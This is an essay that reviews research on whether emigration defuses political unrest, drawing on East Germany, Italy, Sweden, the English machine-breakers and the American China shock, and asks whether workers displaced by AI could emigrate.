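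If a government lets its opponents emigrate, people who only want to move abroad have a reason to make trouble. The government can deter them by also punishing applicants, so that only the most determined opponents persist.

Michel and colleagues tested this by reading more than 500 randomly chosen emigration applications from East Germany, which let an average of 25,000 people a year leave between 1962 and 1988 despite the Berlin Wall. Applicants who had actively opposed the government were more likely to get permission, but also more likely to face surveillance or prison after applying. Leaving was easier for pensioners and harder for professionals.

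Other governments seem to have followed a similar policy. In 1980, Cuba let several thousand current and former political prisoners leave, along with about 10,000 people who had occupied the Peruvian embassy in protest. In the 1940s, Mexico concentrated its permits for temporary work in the United States on regions with unrest and many opposition party members. These cases show that rulers believed emigration could act as a safety valve, as British officials did in nineteenth-century Ireland, but they don't show that it worked.

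In 1983, under pressure from West Germany and the Soviet Union, East Germany recognized the right of citizens with family abroad to apply for an exit visa. The largest wave of departures since the building of the Wall followed. Stanford FSI's research brief *Emigration Policy Under Authoritarianism and Incentives to Break the Law* reports that the working-age share of emigrants rose from 49% to 75%. Lueders's draft paper *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (2021) finds that this wave reduced participation in the revolution of 1989, which suggests that letting people leave weakened the opposition.

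But each departure also gave friends and relatives a contact in the West and an example to follow. Lueders finds that the resulting demand to leave offset part of the reduction in protest. Crime fell at first in counties that had lost more people, but several years later those counties had more political crimes, especially attempts to cross the border illegally. East Germans had learned that breaking the law could help them get a visa.

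Sending opponents abroad carries another risk, since they can organize there. Lenin spent years in exile in Switzerland before leading the Russian Revolution of 1917. In 1922 his government expelled people it saw as possible opponents.

### East Germany in 1989

East Germany had seen no mass demonstrations since 1953, when the authorities violently suppressed an uprising. In the late summer of 1989, Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans crossed it to reach the West. Crowds then marched in Leipzig on thirteen consecutive Mondays, from 25 September to 18 December. The political scientist Lohmann reports that turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, a few days before the Berlin Wall fell.

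In *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006), Pfaff argues that the mass departures from East Germany gave protesters something to rally around, rather than reducing protest by removing discontented people. People who dislike a dictatorship usually can't tell how many others feel the same way, because everyone keeps quiet. When thousands of people abandon their homes and jobs in a few weeks, the discontent becomes public, protesting seems less hopeless, and the government looks weaker.

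The departures also led people with opposite aims to protest. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* describes some demonstrators shouting that they wanted to leave and others replying that they were staying. The second group wanted to reform the country, and watching their neighbours go made that seem more urgent.

Emigration could still weaken protest once enough people had gone. In a 2003 article, Pfaff and the sociologist Kim found that protest rose with departures up to a point, then fell. People often join a demonstration because friends or workmates are going, so protests become harder to organize when too many people leave. The decline in the Leipzig protests after 6 November fits this but is weak evidence. By then the government had opened the border and the old leadership was falling, so many people may have stopped marching because they had got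 what they wanted.

The wave of East German emigration that began after the 1983 reform seems to have reduced protest, while the flight of 1989 at first increased it. One likely reason is that the 1989 departures were more visible. In 1984 families left quietly after long, private dealings with officials, and their neighbours might learn of it only afterwards. In 1989 West German television, which many East Germans could watch, showed crowds crossing the border. The government had also lost control over who left, so it could no longer let its opponents go and keep everyone else.

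### Money sent home

Emigrants can also influence politics through remittances, the money they send home. Irish Americans paid for much of the agitation in Ireland, and more recent emigrants have funded wars. Tamils in North America and Europe financed the Tamil Tigers, who fought the Sri Lankan government from 1983 to 2009. Some Eritreans abroad paid their government a 2% income tax, which helped Eritrea fight Ethiopia from 1998 to 2000.

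Most remittances go to families, however, and their effect on conflict is unclear. They can ease the poverty that drives people to rebel, but they can also give villagers more money to pass on to rebels. Preotu found that countries receiving more remittances had slightly more conflict, but the relationship disappeared after controlling for lasting differences between countries and for trends in each region. Preotu also found weak evidence that remittances were associated with more conflict in less democratic countries, but warns against reading this as cause and effect.

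Evidence on how remittances affect dictatorships is also divided. Preotu cites a 2013 study by Escribà-Folch and colleagues that found remittances made democratization more likely and reduced ruling parties' votes in dictatorships run by a party. Families who receive money from abroad may be less afraid of losing a government job or a food parcel. But Ahmed (2012) found that remittances, like foreign aid, can help autocratic governments survive. If relatives abroad pay for a family's clinic and school fees, the government can spend less on ordinary citizens and more on its supporters.

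Both findings can be true. Remittances probably threaten a ruling party most when it depends on handing out benefits to poor voters, and least when it relies on a small circle of officers and businessmen. Remittances are unlikely to calm politics in every dictatorship.

### Slower political change in Italy

In a democracy, discontented people can vote against the government without much risk, so emigration may affect elections more than revolts. Anelli and Peri (2016), in *Does Emigration Delay Political Change*, studied Italy during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. About 50,000 Italians a year had been moving abroad since 1992, but the number rose quickly from 2010 and reached almost 100,000 in 2014. Nearly all the increase came from people under 45, most of whom went to other European countries where they could work without a visa. They came mainly from northern cities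 and places with many graduates, unlike the southern peasants who emigrated around 1900.

Italian politics was changing at the same time. The Five Star Movement, a new protest party, took about 25% of the vote in 2013, and women and graduates were gaining seats on local councils. Anelli and Peri asked whether these changes were slower in municipalities that lost more people to emigration.

They could not simply compare municipalities, since bad local government might itself drive people away. Their instrument combined how many people from each municipality had moved to each foreign country between 1992 and 2000 with how much better that country's economy did than Italy's between 2009 and 2013. An Italian with a cousin in booming Germany could leave more easily than one with a cousin in struggling Spain.

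Suppose two towns each have 5 former residents abroad for every 100 at home, one group in Germany and the other in Spain. If, relative to Italy's economy, Germany's grew 10% and Spain's shrank 2%, the towns would score 5.5 and 4.9 on the instrument. A third town with 10 former residents in Spain for every 100 at home would score 9.8. The number of earlier emigrants matters far more than where they went. If the towns that lost many people in the 1990s were also politically stagnant for other reasons, Anelli and Peri could mistake that stagnation for an effect of the later emigration. They controlled for income, unemployment and regional differences, and found no link between the instrument and economic conditions before 2008. This makes the problem less likely, but it doesn't directly test for earlier political differences.

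Municipalities with more emigration ended up with older councils that had fewer women and fewer graduates. Higher authorities were more likely to dismiss these councils for corruption or serious inefficiency. Voter turnout was lower, former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi's centre-right party did better, and the Five Star Movement did worse. Net business creation was also lower.

This looks like a safety valve, because discontented people went abroad and the parties they might have backed lost support. The missing votes can explain only part of those losses, because the emigrants of 2010–14 were less than 1% of Italy's population. But a town needs only a few dozen active people to fill a council or start a local party branch, so losing some of them could matter much more than losing their votes.

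It is less clear whether this result counts as stability. Governing parties faced less opposition, but problems build up in a town that keeps electing a corrupt council. Anelli and Peri see the calm as harmful because it delayed improvements in local government.

### The radical right in places people leave

Dancygier, Dehdari and colleagues (2022), in *Emigration and Radical Right Populism*, found the opposite effect on protest voting. They first compared counties in 28 European countries, and radical-right parties did better where more people had left than arrived. This comparison alone is weak evidence that emigration caused the difference, because declining regions differ from thriving ones in many ways, so they then looked closely at Sweden between 2002 and 2018.

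Most of the people leaving Swedish municipalities moved elsewhere in Sweden. Swedish registers record where everyone lives, so Dancygier and colleagues could count departures between elections. They compared these departures with votes in about 5,800 precincts of around 1,200 voters each. They looked at how each precinct changed over time, so a university town with constantly high turnover would not distort the result.

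For each extra departure per 100 residents of a municipality, the vote rose by about 0.4 percentage points for the Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party that once had links to neo-Nazi groups and entered parliament in 2010. The party averaged about 8% of the vote across the five elections, so the effect is substantial. The Social Democrats, who had governed Sweden for most of the previous century, lost about 0.7 points. New arrivals had no measurable effect on the Sweden Democrats' vote, although the party campaigned mainly against immigration.

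Departures can change an election result in two ways. The people who leave may vote differently from those who stay, or the people who stay may change their minds because of what happens to their town. Dancygier and colleagues used surveys from 2017 to 2020 to compare party support among people who had recently moved and people who had not.

The first effect can be estimated from the gap in a party's support between stayers and movers. If one voter in 100 leaves, the party's share changes by about 1% of that gap. Support for the Sweden Democrats was 2.6 points higher among stayers, so their share should rise by 0.01 × 2.6, or about 0.03 points. The table gives the same calculation for three other parties, alongside the changes that Dancygier and colleagues estimated. All figures are in percentage points.

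| Party | Support among movers, compared with stayers | Expected change if nobody changes their mind | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden Democrats | −2.6 | +0.03 | +0.44 |
| Social Democrats | −6.4 | +0.06 | −0.70 |
| Moderates (centre-right) | +2.3 | −0.02 | +0.52 |
| Greens | +2.0 | −0.02 | +0.19 |

The loss of movers' votes explains less than a tenth of the Sweden Democrats' gain, and it predicts a change in the wrong direction for the other three parties. The calculation is rough, because movers gave their views in surveys taken after they had moved, and the new city may have changed those views. But even if nobody who left had supported the Sweden Democrats, the party's share would have risen by only about 0.1 points. Most of the effect must come from people who stayed, or from something else that changed in the same places.

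Other results suggest that some of the people who stayed changed their minds. Departures from the wider municipality raised the Sweden Democrats' vote even after Dancygier and colleagues controlled for departures from the precinct itself. The effect was strongest in thinly populated municipalities and in those already shrinking in the 1990s, and close to zero in densely populated ones. Losing a few families can close a school or end a bus route in a small town, but has little effect in a city.

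Dancygier and colleagues also interviewed 12 party officials. One Social Democratic mayor described the strain of living in a place that outsiders treated as a sign of failure. A former Social Democratic minister for rural affairs joked, "Every time someone hits a pothole, the Sweden Democrats gain five votes." Of 366 newspaper articles about people leaving, 59% mentioned worse public services, 48% a lack of jobs, and only 9% the arrival of immigrants.

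The main objection is that economic decline may cause both the departures and the votes. If a sawmill closes, some workers leave and others turn against the government, even if they don't mind their neighbours going. Dancygier and colleagues controlled for unemployment, income and inequality and allowed for different trends in different kinds of municipality, and the result held. They calculate that a hidden cause would have to be about six times as strong as unemployment to explain it away. But unemployment is a weak benchmark here, because they measure it as the share of all adults without a job, which also counts students and pensioners and could easily miss the closing of a sawmill.

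Radical-right voting may also cause emigration, in which case the two could reinforce each other. Docquier and Vasilakis (2024), in *Migrants' Self-Selection and the Vicious Circle of Right-Wing Populism*, examined 628 elections in 55 countries. They found that a one-standard-deviation rise in their index of right-wing populism increased emigration by 10% to 15% among university-educated people but had no clear effect among less-educated people. Reverse causation probably doesn't explain the Swedish result, because the Sweden Democrats' vote was not already higher in places that later lost more people.

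Sweden may not be typical, either. *Emigration as an Electoral Issue* (Visconti and Kyriazi, 2026) used a 2021 survey of Ireland and eight countries in southern and eastern Europe, and found no general link between worrying about emigration and supporting the radical right. Worried people were less likely to support the governing parties, but only if they already trusted politics. The paper also cites studies of Spain, where depopulation helped mainstream parties as much as the radical right, and of the Netherlands, where populists gained no extra votes in places with shrinking populations. The survey measures worry rather than departures, so it doesn't directly contradict the Swedish result, but it does suggest that the radical right gains only where it persuades voters that the established parties have neglected them.

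### What decides the direction

Young and educated people left both Italy and Sweden, but the protest party lost votes in Italy, where it was the Five Star Movement, and gained them in Sweden, where it was the Sweden Democrats. The Five Star Movement drew mainly on young, left-leaning voters, the group most likely to go abroad, while the Sweden Democrats did better among people who stayed. This probably explains the different results. Emigration therefore weakens a protest party whose supporters leave, but it can strengthen one that represents the people left behind.

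Emigration may also bring a government relief at first and political trouble later. The Italian wave lasted about five years, long enough for a town to lose possible leaders but hardly long enough for its schools and shops to close. The Swedish results cover 16 years, and some of the municipalities had been shrinking for much longer. The calming effect on conflict that Preotu found appeared only within about five years. Likewise, the Italian municipalities that sent the most people abroad before 1920 declined only slowly.

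Ties to emigrants can change politics at home in either direction, depending on where the emigrants live. In Moldova, a 2014 study by Mahmoud and colleagues, cited by Anelli and Peri, found that the Communist Party got fewer votes in 2009 in communities with more emigrants in Western Europe and more votes in communities with more emigrants in Russia. Emigrants seem to pass on political views from the places where they live, and money alone would not explain these opposite effects.

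Even within one country, Mexico, the evidence is mixed. Hansen (1988) thought that emigration to the United States relieved pressure on a government that had long faced little opposition. Pfutze (2012) found that Mexican municipalities with many emigrants were more likely to vote for opposition parties. Both could be right if emigration first removed discontented people and later gave their families money and new ideas. Many Mexicans came home from the United States during the Great Depression, and Sellars (2014) found that their return, unlike the earlier departures, increased pressure on the government for land reform.

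What people can do with their discontent depends on the type of government. In a democracy, those who stay can vote against the established parties at the next election without having to organize first. In a dictatorship, rulers can choose which opponents to let go, and the remaining discontent may stay hidden until something like the flight of 1989 exposes it. Even so, emigration doesn't seem to make governments more oppressive. Preotu found no sign that it led to more autocracy, repression or corruption within about five years, and Docquier and colleagues (2013) found that emigration to rich countries made the countries of origin more democratic overall.

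Emigration strengthened the unions of nineteenth-century Swedish workers, possibly because the workers could leave freely and had relatives abroad to help them, while employers at home still needed their labor.

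## What have displaced workers done when they could not easily leave?

Unlike those Swedish employers, English farmers who bought threshing machines in the 1820s needed fewer men in winter, and most of the laborers were too poor to travel far for other work. These laborers resemble workers displaced by AI more closely than the emigrants do, because they lost their jobs to machines. So do the textile workers who smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the factory workers who lost jobs to robots or Chinese imports in the past thirty years.

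### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

Labourers used to thresh grain by hand in winter, knocking it loose from its husks with a flail. This work brought in up to half of their winter income. Horse-powered threshing machines made each worker about five times as productive, and water-powered ones about ten times. Women and boys could help run the machines, so men lost their winter pay without gaining skilled jobs.

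In August 1830 labourers in Kent began breaking machines. Unrest spread through 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on officials. Many people signed threatening letters "Swing", and the unrest became known as the Swing riots.

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) estimated how much of the rioting threshing machines had caused. Nobody had counted the machines at the time, so they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, published between January 1800 and July 1830, for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes, the smallest units of local government. Some advertised a farm that came with a machine, and others listed a manufacturer's customers. They added the machines mentioned in official surveys of farming. Riots broke out in 13.6% of parishes with no recorded machine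 and in 26.1% of parishes with at least one.

That comparison could understate the effect of machines if farmers who feared trouble avoided buying them, or overstate it if something else encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrumental variable. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which in Britain was harder to grow on heavy clay than on lighter soil. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines, but they had similar population densities, occupations and spending on poor relief, and they had seen about as much unrest as other parishes before 1830.

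Parishes where all the soil was heavy had on average 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than parishes with no heavy soil. Dividing 0.218 by 0.034 gives 6.4 extra riots for each extra machine. Comparing parishes directly, without using soil, gives only about 0.4 extra riots per extra machine.

Much of this gap probably comes from machines the newspapers never mentioned. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in the advertisements. If the records included about one machine in nine everywhere, 6.4 riots per recorded machine would mean about 0.7 riots per actual machine.

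Even so, the estimate of 6.4 riots per recorded machine looks too high. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines and 0.31 riots, so the estimate implies that machines caused 0.40 riots per parish, more than took place. Counting unrecorded machines wouldn't change this, because nine times as many machines, each causing a ninth as many riots, give the same total. The margin of error runs from about 3 to 10 riots per recorded machine, and even at the bottom of that range, machines would account for almost two-thirds of the riots. Soil may also have affected unrest in some other way, perhaps because wheat districts had larger farms and more men without land.

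Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* points out that farmers in many places had used threshing machines for decades before anyone attacked them. In West Sussex the attacks came almost forty years after the first machine. Crowds also demanded higher wages and better treatment from poor-relief officials, and in parts of Kent and Sussex they paid little attention to machines. The riots followed a poor harvest and news of revolution in France. Machines most likely made labourers poorer over many years, and the crisis of 1830 then led them to revolt.

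### Where other work was near

If the chance to leave prevents unrest, threshing machines should have caused fewer riots in places where labourers could find other jobs. Caprettini and Voth measured each parish's distance to the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres and divided the parishes into a nearer and a farther half. Each machine was associated with about a third as many extra riots in the nearer half as in the farther half. They conclude that workers near the towns could choose what Hirschman called exit instead of voice.

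This is the most direct support for the safety-valve idea from any case of displacement by machines, but it is weak. Each half contained too few parishes for the soil method to work, so the result comes from a direct comparison, which Caprettini and Voth call suggestive. They also measured distance rather than actual moves, and the dividing line was about 74 kilometres, at least two days' walk. Rioting may have been reduced because labour was scarce near the towns and farmers had to pay more to keep their workers, rather than because discontented men had left.

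Access to land seems to have had a similar effect. Many labourers had once kept a cow or a few sheep on common land, so they did not depend entirely on winter wages. Landowners then enclosed the commons and turned them into private farms. Threshing machines were associated with more riots in districts with more enclosure. Again, this is only a direct comparison, but it suggests that a fallback could reduce unrest even if no one moves.

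The spinning jenny, which let one person spin many threads at once, is an older example. According to Griffin, crowds around Blackburn and Bolton burned the first jennies in 1768 and 1769, then grudgingly accepted them as the growing cotton industry hired the people the machines had displaced. In Somerset, protests in 1776 and 1781 delayed their widespread use until the late 1780s. But growth did not prevent further violence in Lancashire. After larger, powered jennies arrived there in the late 1770s, a crowd destroyed a mill at Birkacre after guards had shot two of the attackers dead.

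Opportunities elsewhere therefore seem to have reduced riots in England, while in Sweden they probably strengthened unions. Both effects could be real, because a worker who can leave risks less by joining a union and is also less likely to be hungry enough to riot.

### The Luddites

Britain's best-known machine-breakers, the Luddites, were skilled workers rather than farm labourers. Their uprising began near Nottingham in March 1811 and spread the next year to Yorkshire, Lancashire and Cheshire. A wartime blockade and the closing of American ports had badly damaged trade, and two bad harvests had made food expensive. The Luddites could not easily emigrate, because British law forbade skilled artisans to leave the country until 1824.

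Randall (2006), in *‘Engines of Mischief’*, treats the rising as three regional disputes that shared a name.

| Region | Main group of workers | What they attacked | What they gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nottinghamshire and nearby counties | Stocking knitters | Wide frames used to make cheap stockings | Higher rates for a few months |
| West Yorkshire | Croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth | Shearing frames | Small workshops gave up the frames, but large mills kept them |
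| Lancashire and Cheshire | Cotton weavers | Power looms | At least one firm stopped using them |

The Nottingham knitters worked on machines themselves, and they objected to how employers were using them rather than to machinery itself. Employers were using wide frames to make poor-quality stockings with cheaper, less skilled labor, and were cutting the rate for each piece. At first the knitters removed parts from the frames without damaging them. When the employers would not compromise, crowds began smashing the frames, and by early 1812 a local newspaper was reporting nearly a hundred broken in a week.

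Croppers in Yorkshire faced machines that could replace them completely. In April 1812, about 300 people destroyed the frames at a mill near Wakefield. Three days later, the owner of Rawfolds mill and a guard of soldiers drove off another attack and fatally wounded two of the attackers. Luddites then murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall. In Lancashire, rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam looms, causing more than £6,000 of damage.

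Many who took part were not losing their own jobs. Neither of the men killed at Rawfolds worked in the woollen trade. Seven people died in the fighting at a Lancashire mill; two were cotton workers, and the rest included miners and a baker. Randall reports that whole communities refused to inform on the attackers until the authorities turned to much harsher methods. Counting only the people whose jobs were at risk would have underestimated the unrest.

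### What the machine-breakers won

The government sent about 13,000 troops, according to EBSCO. In March 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, up from a maximum of fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. Nottingham's town clerk had warned that informers would stop cooperating if their evidence could hang someone. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged three men for Horsfall's murder and then fourteen others on a single day, as Executed Today's *1813* recounts. By then repression and improved trade had helped end the main wave, though smaller outbreaks continued until 1816.

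The Luddites' gains were small and mostly temporary. Nottingham employers agreed to better rates in March 1811 and again that winter, but many broke the agreements. The knitters then collected more than 10,000 signatures within days for a bill to regulate their trade, but the House of Lords rejected it in July 1812. In Yorkshire the croppers frightened small workshops into giving up shearing frames, but they could not defeat the large mills, whose lower costs threatened to drive the workshops out of business.

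The farm labourers of 1830 were punished more harshly but kept machines out of use for longer. The authorities imprisoned 644 people, transported 505 and executed 19. Many farmers who had raised wages soon cut them again. But Griffin finds that in many districts threshing machines did not return to general use until the 1840s, because replacing them was expensive and farmers who tried risked arson. In a 2017 draft of *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth reported that areas that had rioted were slower to adopt new technology and patent inventions for decades afterwards.

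One reason for the difference is probably that troops could guard a few large mills but not thousands of barns. Anyone who tried to stop an AI system by force would face a target more like the guarded mill at Rawfolds, since the software can run in a guarded data centre far from the workers it replaces.

The riots may also have changed national politics. Caprettini and Voth cite a 2015 study by Aidt and Franck that links the riots to the reforms that followed, chiefly the Reform Act of 1832. The Act gave more men the vote, but hardly any of them were farm labourers.

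### Robots and the radical right

Factory workers who lost jobs to industrial robots after 1990 did not destroy the robots. They could vote, and in most of Western Europe they could also claim unemployment benefits. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied how such workers voted.

A person's current job does not reliably show whether they have lost out to robots. A welder who lost his job to a robot and now drives a delivery van would look safe from factory automation. Anelli and colleagues therefore estimated how likely each person would have been to hold each kind of job in the labor market before automation. They combined this with a score for how easily machines could do each job and with how fast the person's country was installing robots that year. The van driver still counts as exposed,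 because someone like him would probably have been a welder before automation.

People more exposed to robot adoption were more likely to support the radical right, even after Anelli and colleagues controlled for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing social status, traditional cultural views and the effects of globalization. The same pattern appears across voting districts in fourteen Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. The district comparison uses robot adoption in other countries as an instrumental variable, which reduces the risk that local politics or a local slump explains the result.

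Stanig told PsyPost that the study documents one process among several, so it doesn't show that robots were the main cause of the radical right's rise. He also suspects that the reaction took a right-wing form partly because unions had declined, which he and his colleagues planned to test. If he is right, the political effects of displacement depend on which organizations take up workers' grievances. The Swedish labor movement of 1909 recruited workers with grievances about jobs and pay, whereas many such workers in the past thirty years had no strong union to join.

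Colantone told Bocconi University that people who lose from automation tend to vote much like those who lose from trade, but he sees one hopeful difference. Import competition ruined whole industrial districts, he said, while the firms that install robots are usually successful, so in principle they earn money that governments could use to help displaced workers.

### American regions that lost factories

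After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its exports grew rapidly, and American towns that made clothing, furniture or electronics lost many of their factories. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) found that workers in these towns became less likely to take a job elsewhere. Most economists had expected them to move to places that China's exports had hurt less, which was possible in principle because the United States has one language and no border controls between states.

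Autor and colleagues followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019. They compared commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, by how much local industries competed with Chinese imports. They used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries as the instrumental variable because those exports reflect China's growth rather than conditions in American towns. The table gives the effect of one standard deviation more exposure to Chinese import competition. The first three rows are percentages of the working-age population in 2000, and the last is the change in the share of working-age people with a job.

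| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of people with a job | −1.4 | −1.0 |

The loss of 1.4 points is large, since manufacturing employed only 10.6% of working-age adults in 2000. By 2019 these places had more jobs than they would have had otherwise, but a smaller share of their people were working because the population had also grown. Most of the new jobs were in low-paying industries such as shops, restaurants and care. They went mostly to people who had been children in 2000 and to immigrants taking their first American job, and rarely to former factory workers.

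An area with 100,000 working-age adults in 2000 and one standard deviation more exposure would have lost 1,400 manufacturing jobs by 2019. Only a net 200 or so workers would have moved from manufacturing into other local jobs. About 290 fewer residents would have been working elsewhere, and about 580 fewer people would have moved in from other areas for work, so the area would have lost workers through migration only because fewer people came.

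Autor and colleagues suggest three reasons why people stayed, though they could not determine which mattered most. Some could not afford to move or did not want to leave family and friends. Benefits bought more in a depressed town, where living costs had fallen. The places they might have moved to were often losing factories as well. Other research finds that less-educated Americans did move after the collapse of coal mining and after some mass layoffs.

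Much of the long-run decline in factory work came from people who never started it. Fewer young white men without a college degree, who had traditionally filled these jobs, took manufacturing work in areas that competed with Chinese exports. Someone who never gets a first job has no employer to strike against and is not counted in layoffs. If AI mainly reduces hiring, the same may be true of young people who would otherwise have started office jobs.

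### How the American regions voted

*Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) studied congressional and presidential elections between 2000 and 2016. Counties with more exposure to trade shifted towards Republican presidential candidates. In elections to Congress, exposed counties with a white majority became more likely to elect a conservative Republican, while those where most residents belonged to ethnic minorities became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both.

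Autor and colleagues describe this as "strong though not definitive evidence" of a realignment, which they find began before the 2016 election. People facing similar economic losses moved in opposite directions, so the shift was not simply a vote against whoever held office. In other work, Autor and colleagues linked Chinese import competition to more child poverty, and Pierce and Schott linked it to more deaths from risky behavior. Displaced workers can therefore suffer a great deal without protesting together.

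### Riots and votes

Hardly any of the English machine-breakers could vote, and many had little hope of other work. Workers in modern Europe and America could vote, and some turned to parties or candidates further from the centre. Displaced people seem to use whatever means of protest are open to them, and the vote gives them a safer one than arson.

The evidence for this is thin. The violent cases come from one country within about twenty years, while the voting cases come from Western Europe and the United States over the past few decades. Many of the workers in the voting cases faced robots and Chinese imports at the same time. The two groups also differ in much more than the right to vote. Modern workers were richer and had unemployment insurance, and Voth told the American Economic Association that such support becomes more important as technology destroys more jobs.

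The shocks also differed in size. Threshing machines threatened up to half the winter income of farm labourers, the largest group of workers in most English counties. Recent technologies have displaced smaller groups more gradually. Voters, too, might riot if they lost that much income that quickly.

Whether workers could vote does not fully explain how they protested. Italian men could vote in 1920, and workers still occupied factories. The Chartists could not vote, and most of them petitioned and marched rather than burning property. The Nottingham knitters used both peaceful and violent methods. Their association had helped to elect a member of Parliament in 1778, and they turned back to Parliament in 1812 after frame-breaking failed. Workers seem to choose between peaceful and violent protest partly by which one they expect to work, and having the vote is only one influence on that expectation.

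The cases may also exaggerate how often displacement leads to protest, since historians write about the Luddites because they fought back. Telephone operators and typists lost their work to machines in the twentieth century without starting riots or founding parties. Caprettini and Voth describe social unrest caused by technological unemployment as rare so far. Far more displaced workers have probably taken worse jobs or stopped working than have rebelled as workers did in 1812 and 1830.

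## Could workers displaced by AI emigrate?

Most people who lost work to machines or imports stayed where they were, but that doesn't mean they had nowhere to go. Whether workers displaced by AI have somewhere to go depends on who they are and which employers still want workers. American payroll records and surveys now show fairly clearly who these workers are, though economists disagree about how many there are.

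### Who is losing work

The clearest signs of displacement are among workers in their early twenties. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month and ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment for this age group in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). In data through July 2025, the gap was 15%.

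Older workers in the same occupations show no such gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by 4%, compared with 6% overall. Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer beginners, and the declines were in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do tasks better.

Kaymak (2026) reaches a similar result in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, using movements in and out of unemployment. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young, because workers there are taking longer to find new jobs. They are not losing jobs any faster. According to *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, graduates with the most exposed degrees were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first and earned 13% less, partly because more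 of them went into lower-paying industries.

*Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) compares two rankings of jobs by their exposure to AI. In both, management, business, legal and computer jobs are the most exposed, and manual and service jobs the least. So the people who would need to emigrate are about the same age as the emigrants of 1900, but they have degrees and hoped to work in offices.

### How large the losses are

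Employers still attribute few layoffs to AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026 alone. But the count includes only cuts that a company announced and attributed to AI, so it leaves out jobs that employers never advertised, which probably matter more to people in their twenties.

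The monthly figures also swing widely. Employers blamed AI for 1,265 planned job cuts in October and 20,992 in November, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The Chinese financial site 中财网 reports in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) that the companies behind November's cuts were no longer mainly in technology. According to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026), AI accounted for 21% of all cuts announced from January to November, but total cuts were 41% lower than a year earlier.

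Some researchers find no effect on unemployment. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, when new graduates were looking for work, unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates, or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't actively searching did not change the result. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

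These findings conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who can't get a marketing job and works in a shop instead still counts as employed, so the unemployment rate misses the loss, while the payroll data show one fewer young person in marketing. Some of the conflict is real, though. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their gap shrinks when they control for education, that exposed and unexposed jobs were already diverging before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap. Interest rates also rose in 2022, and the shift to remote work made beginners harder to train. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The fairest summary may come from *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), which calls AI an important but not dominant reason why unemployed Americans are taking longer to find work. About half of the slowdown comes from less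 exposed workers.

Economists also disagree about whether AI reduces jobs or pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find fewer jobs but no change in base pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, finds slower wage growth in the occupations that use AI most, but no job losses. The largest effect is among service workers, whom most rankings place among the least exposed to AI, so the result needs confirming.

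Forecast job losses from AI are much larger than the losses so far. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman's economists expect one more year of little displacement before it grows. One of them, Joseph Briggs, estimates that up to 9% of American workers could lose their jobs during the transition, mostly in recessions. Clerical and machine-operating jobs also disappeared in steps, during the downturns of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. The consultancy McKinsey projects that 6 to 16 million Americans may have to change occupation by 2035.

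Sceptics quoted in the same article doubt that a wave of job losses is coming. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to do more checking and supervising as AI takes over their core tasks, and the writer Richard Hanania thinks managers keep staff for reasons unrelated to output, such as having someone to share the blame. Their doubts fit the data so far, but those data mostly reflect how employers used earlier, weaker models, and by Goldman's count only a quarter of American workplaces use AI at all. It therefore seems safer to treat today's job losses as a lower limit than as a forecast.

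### What has changed since 1900

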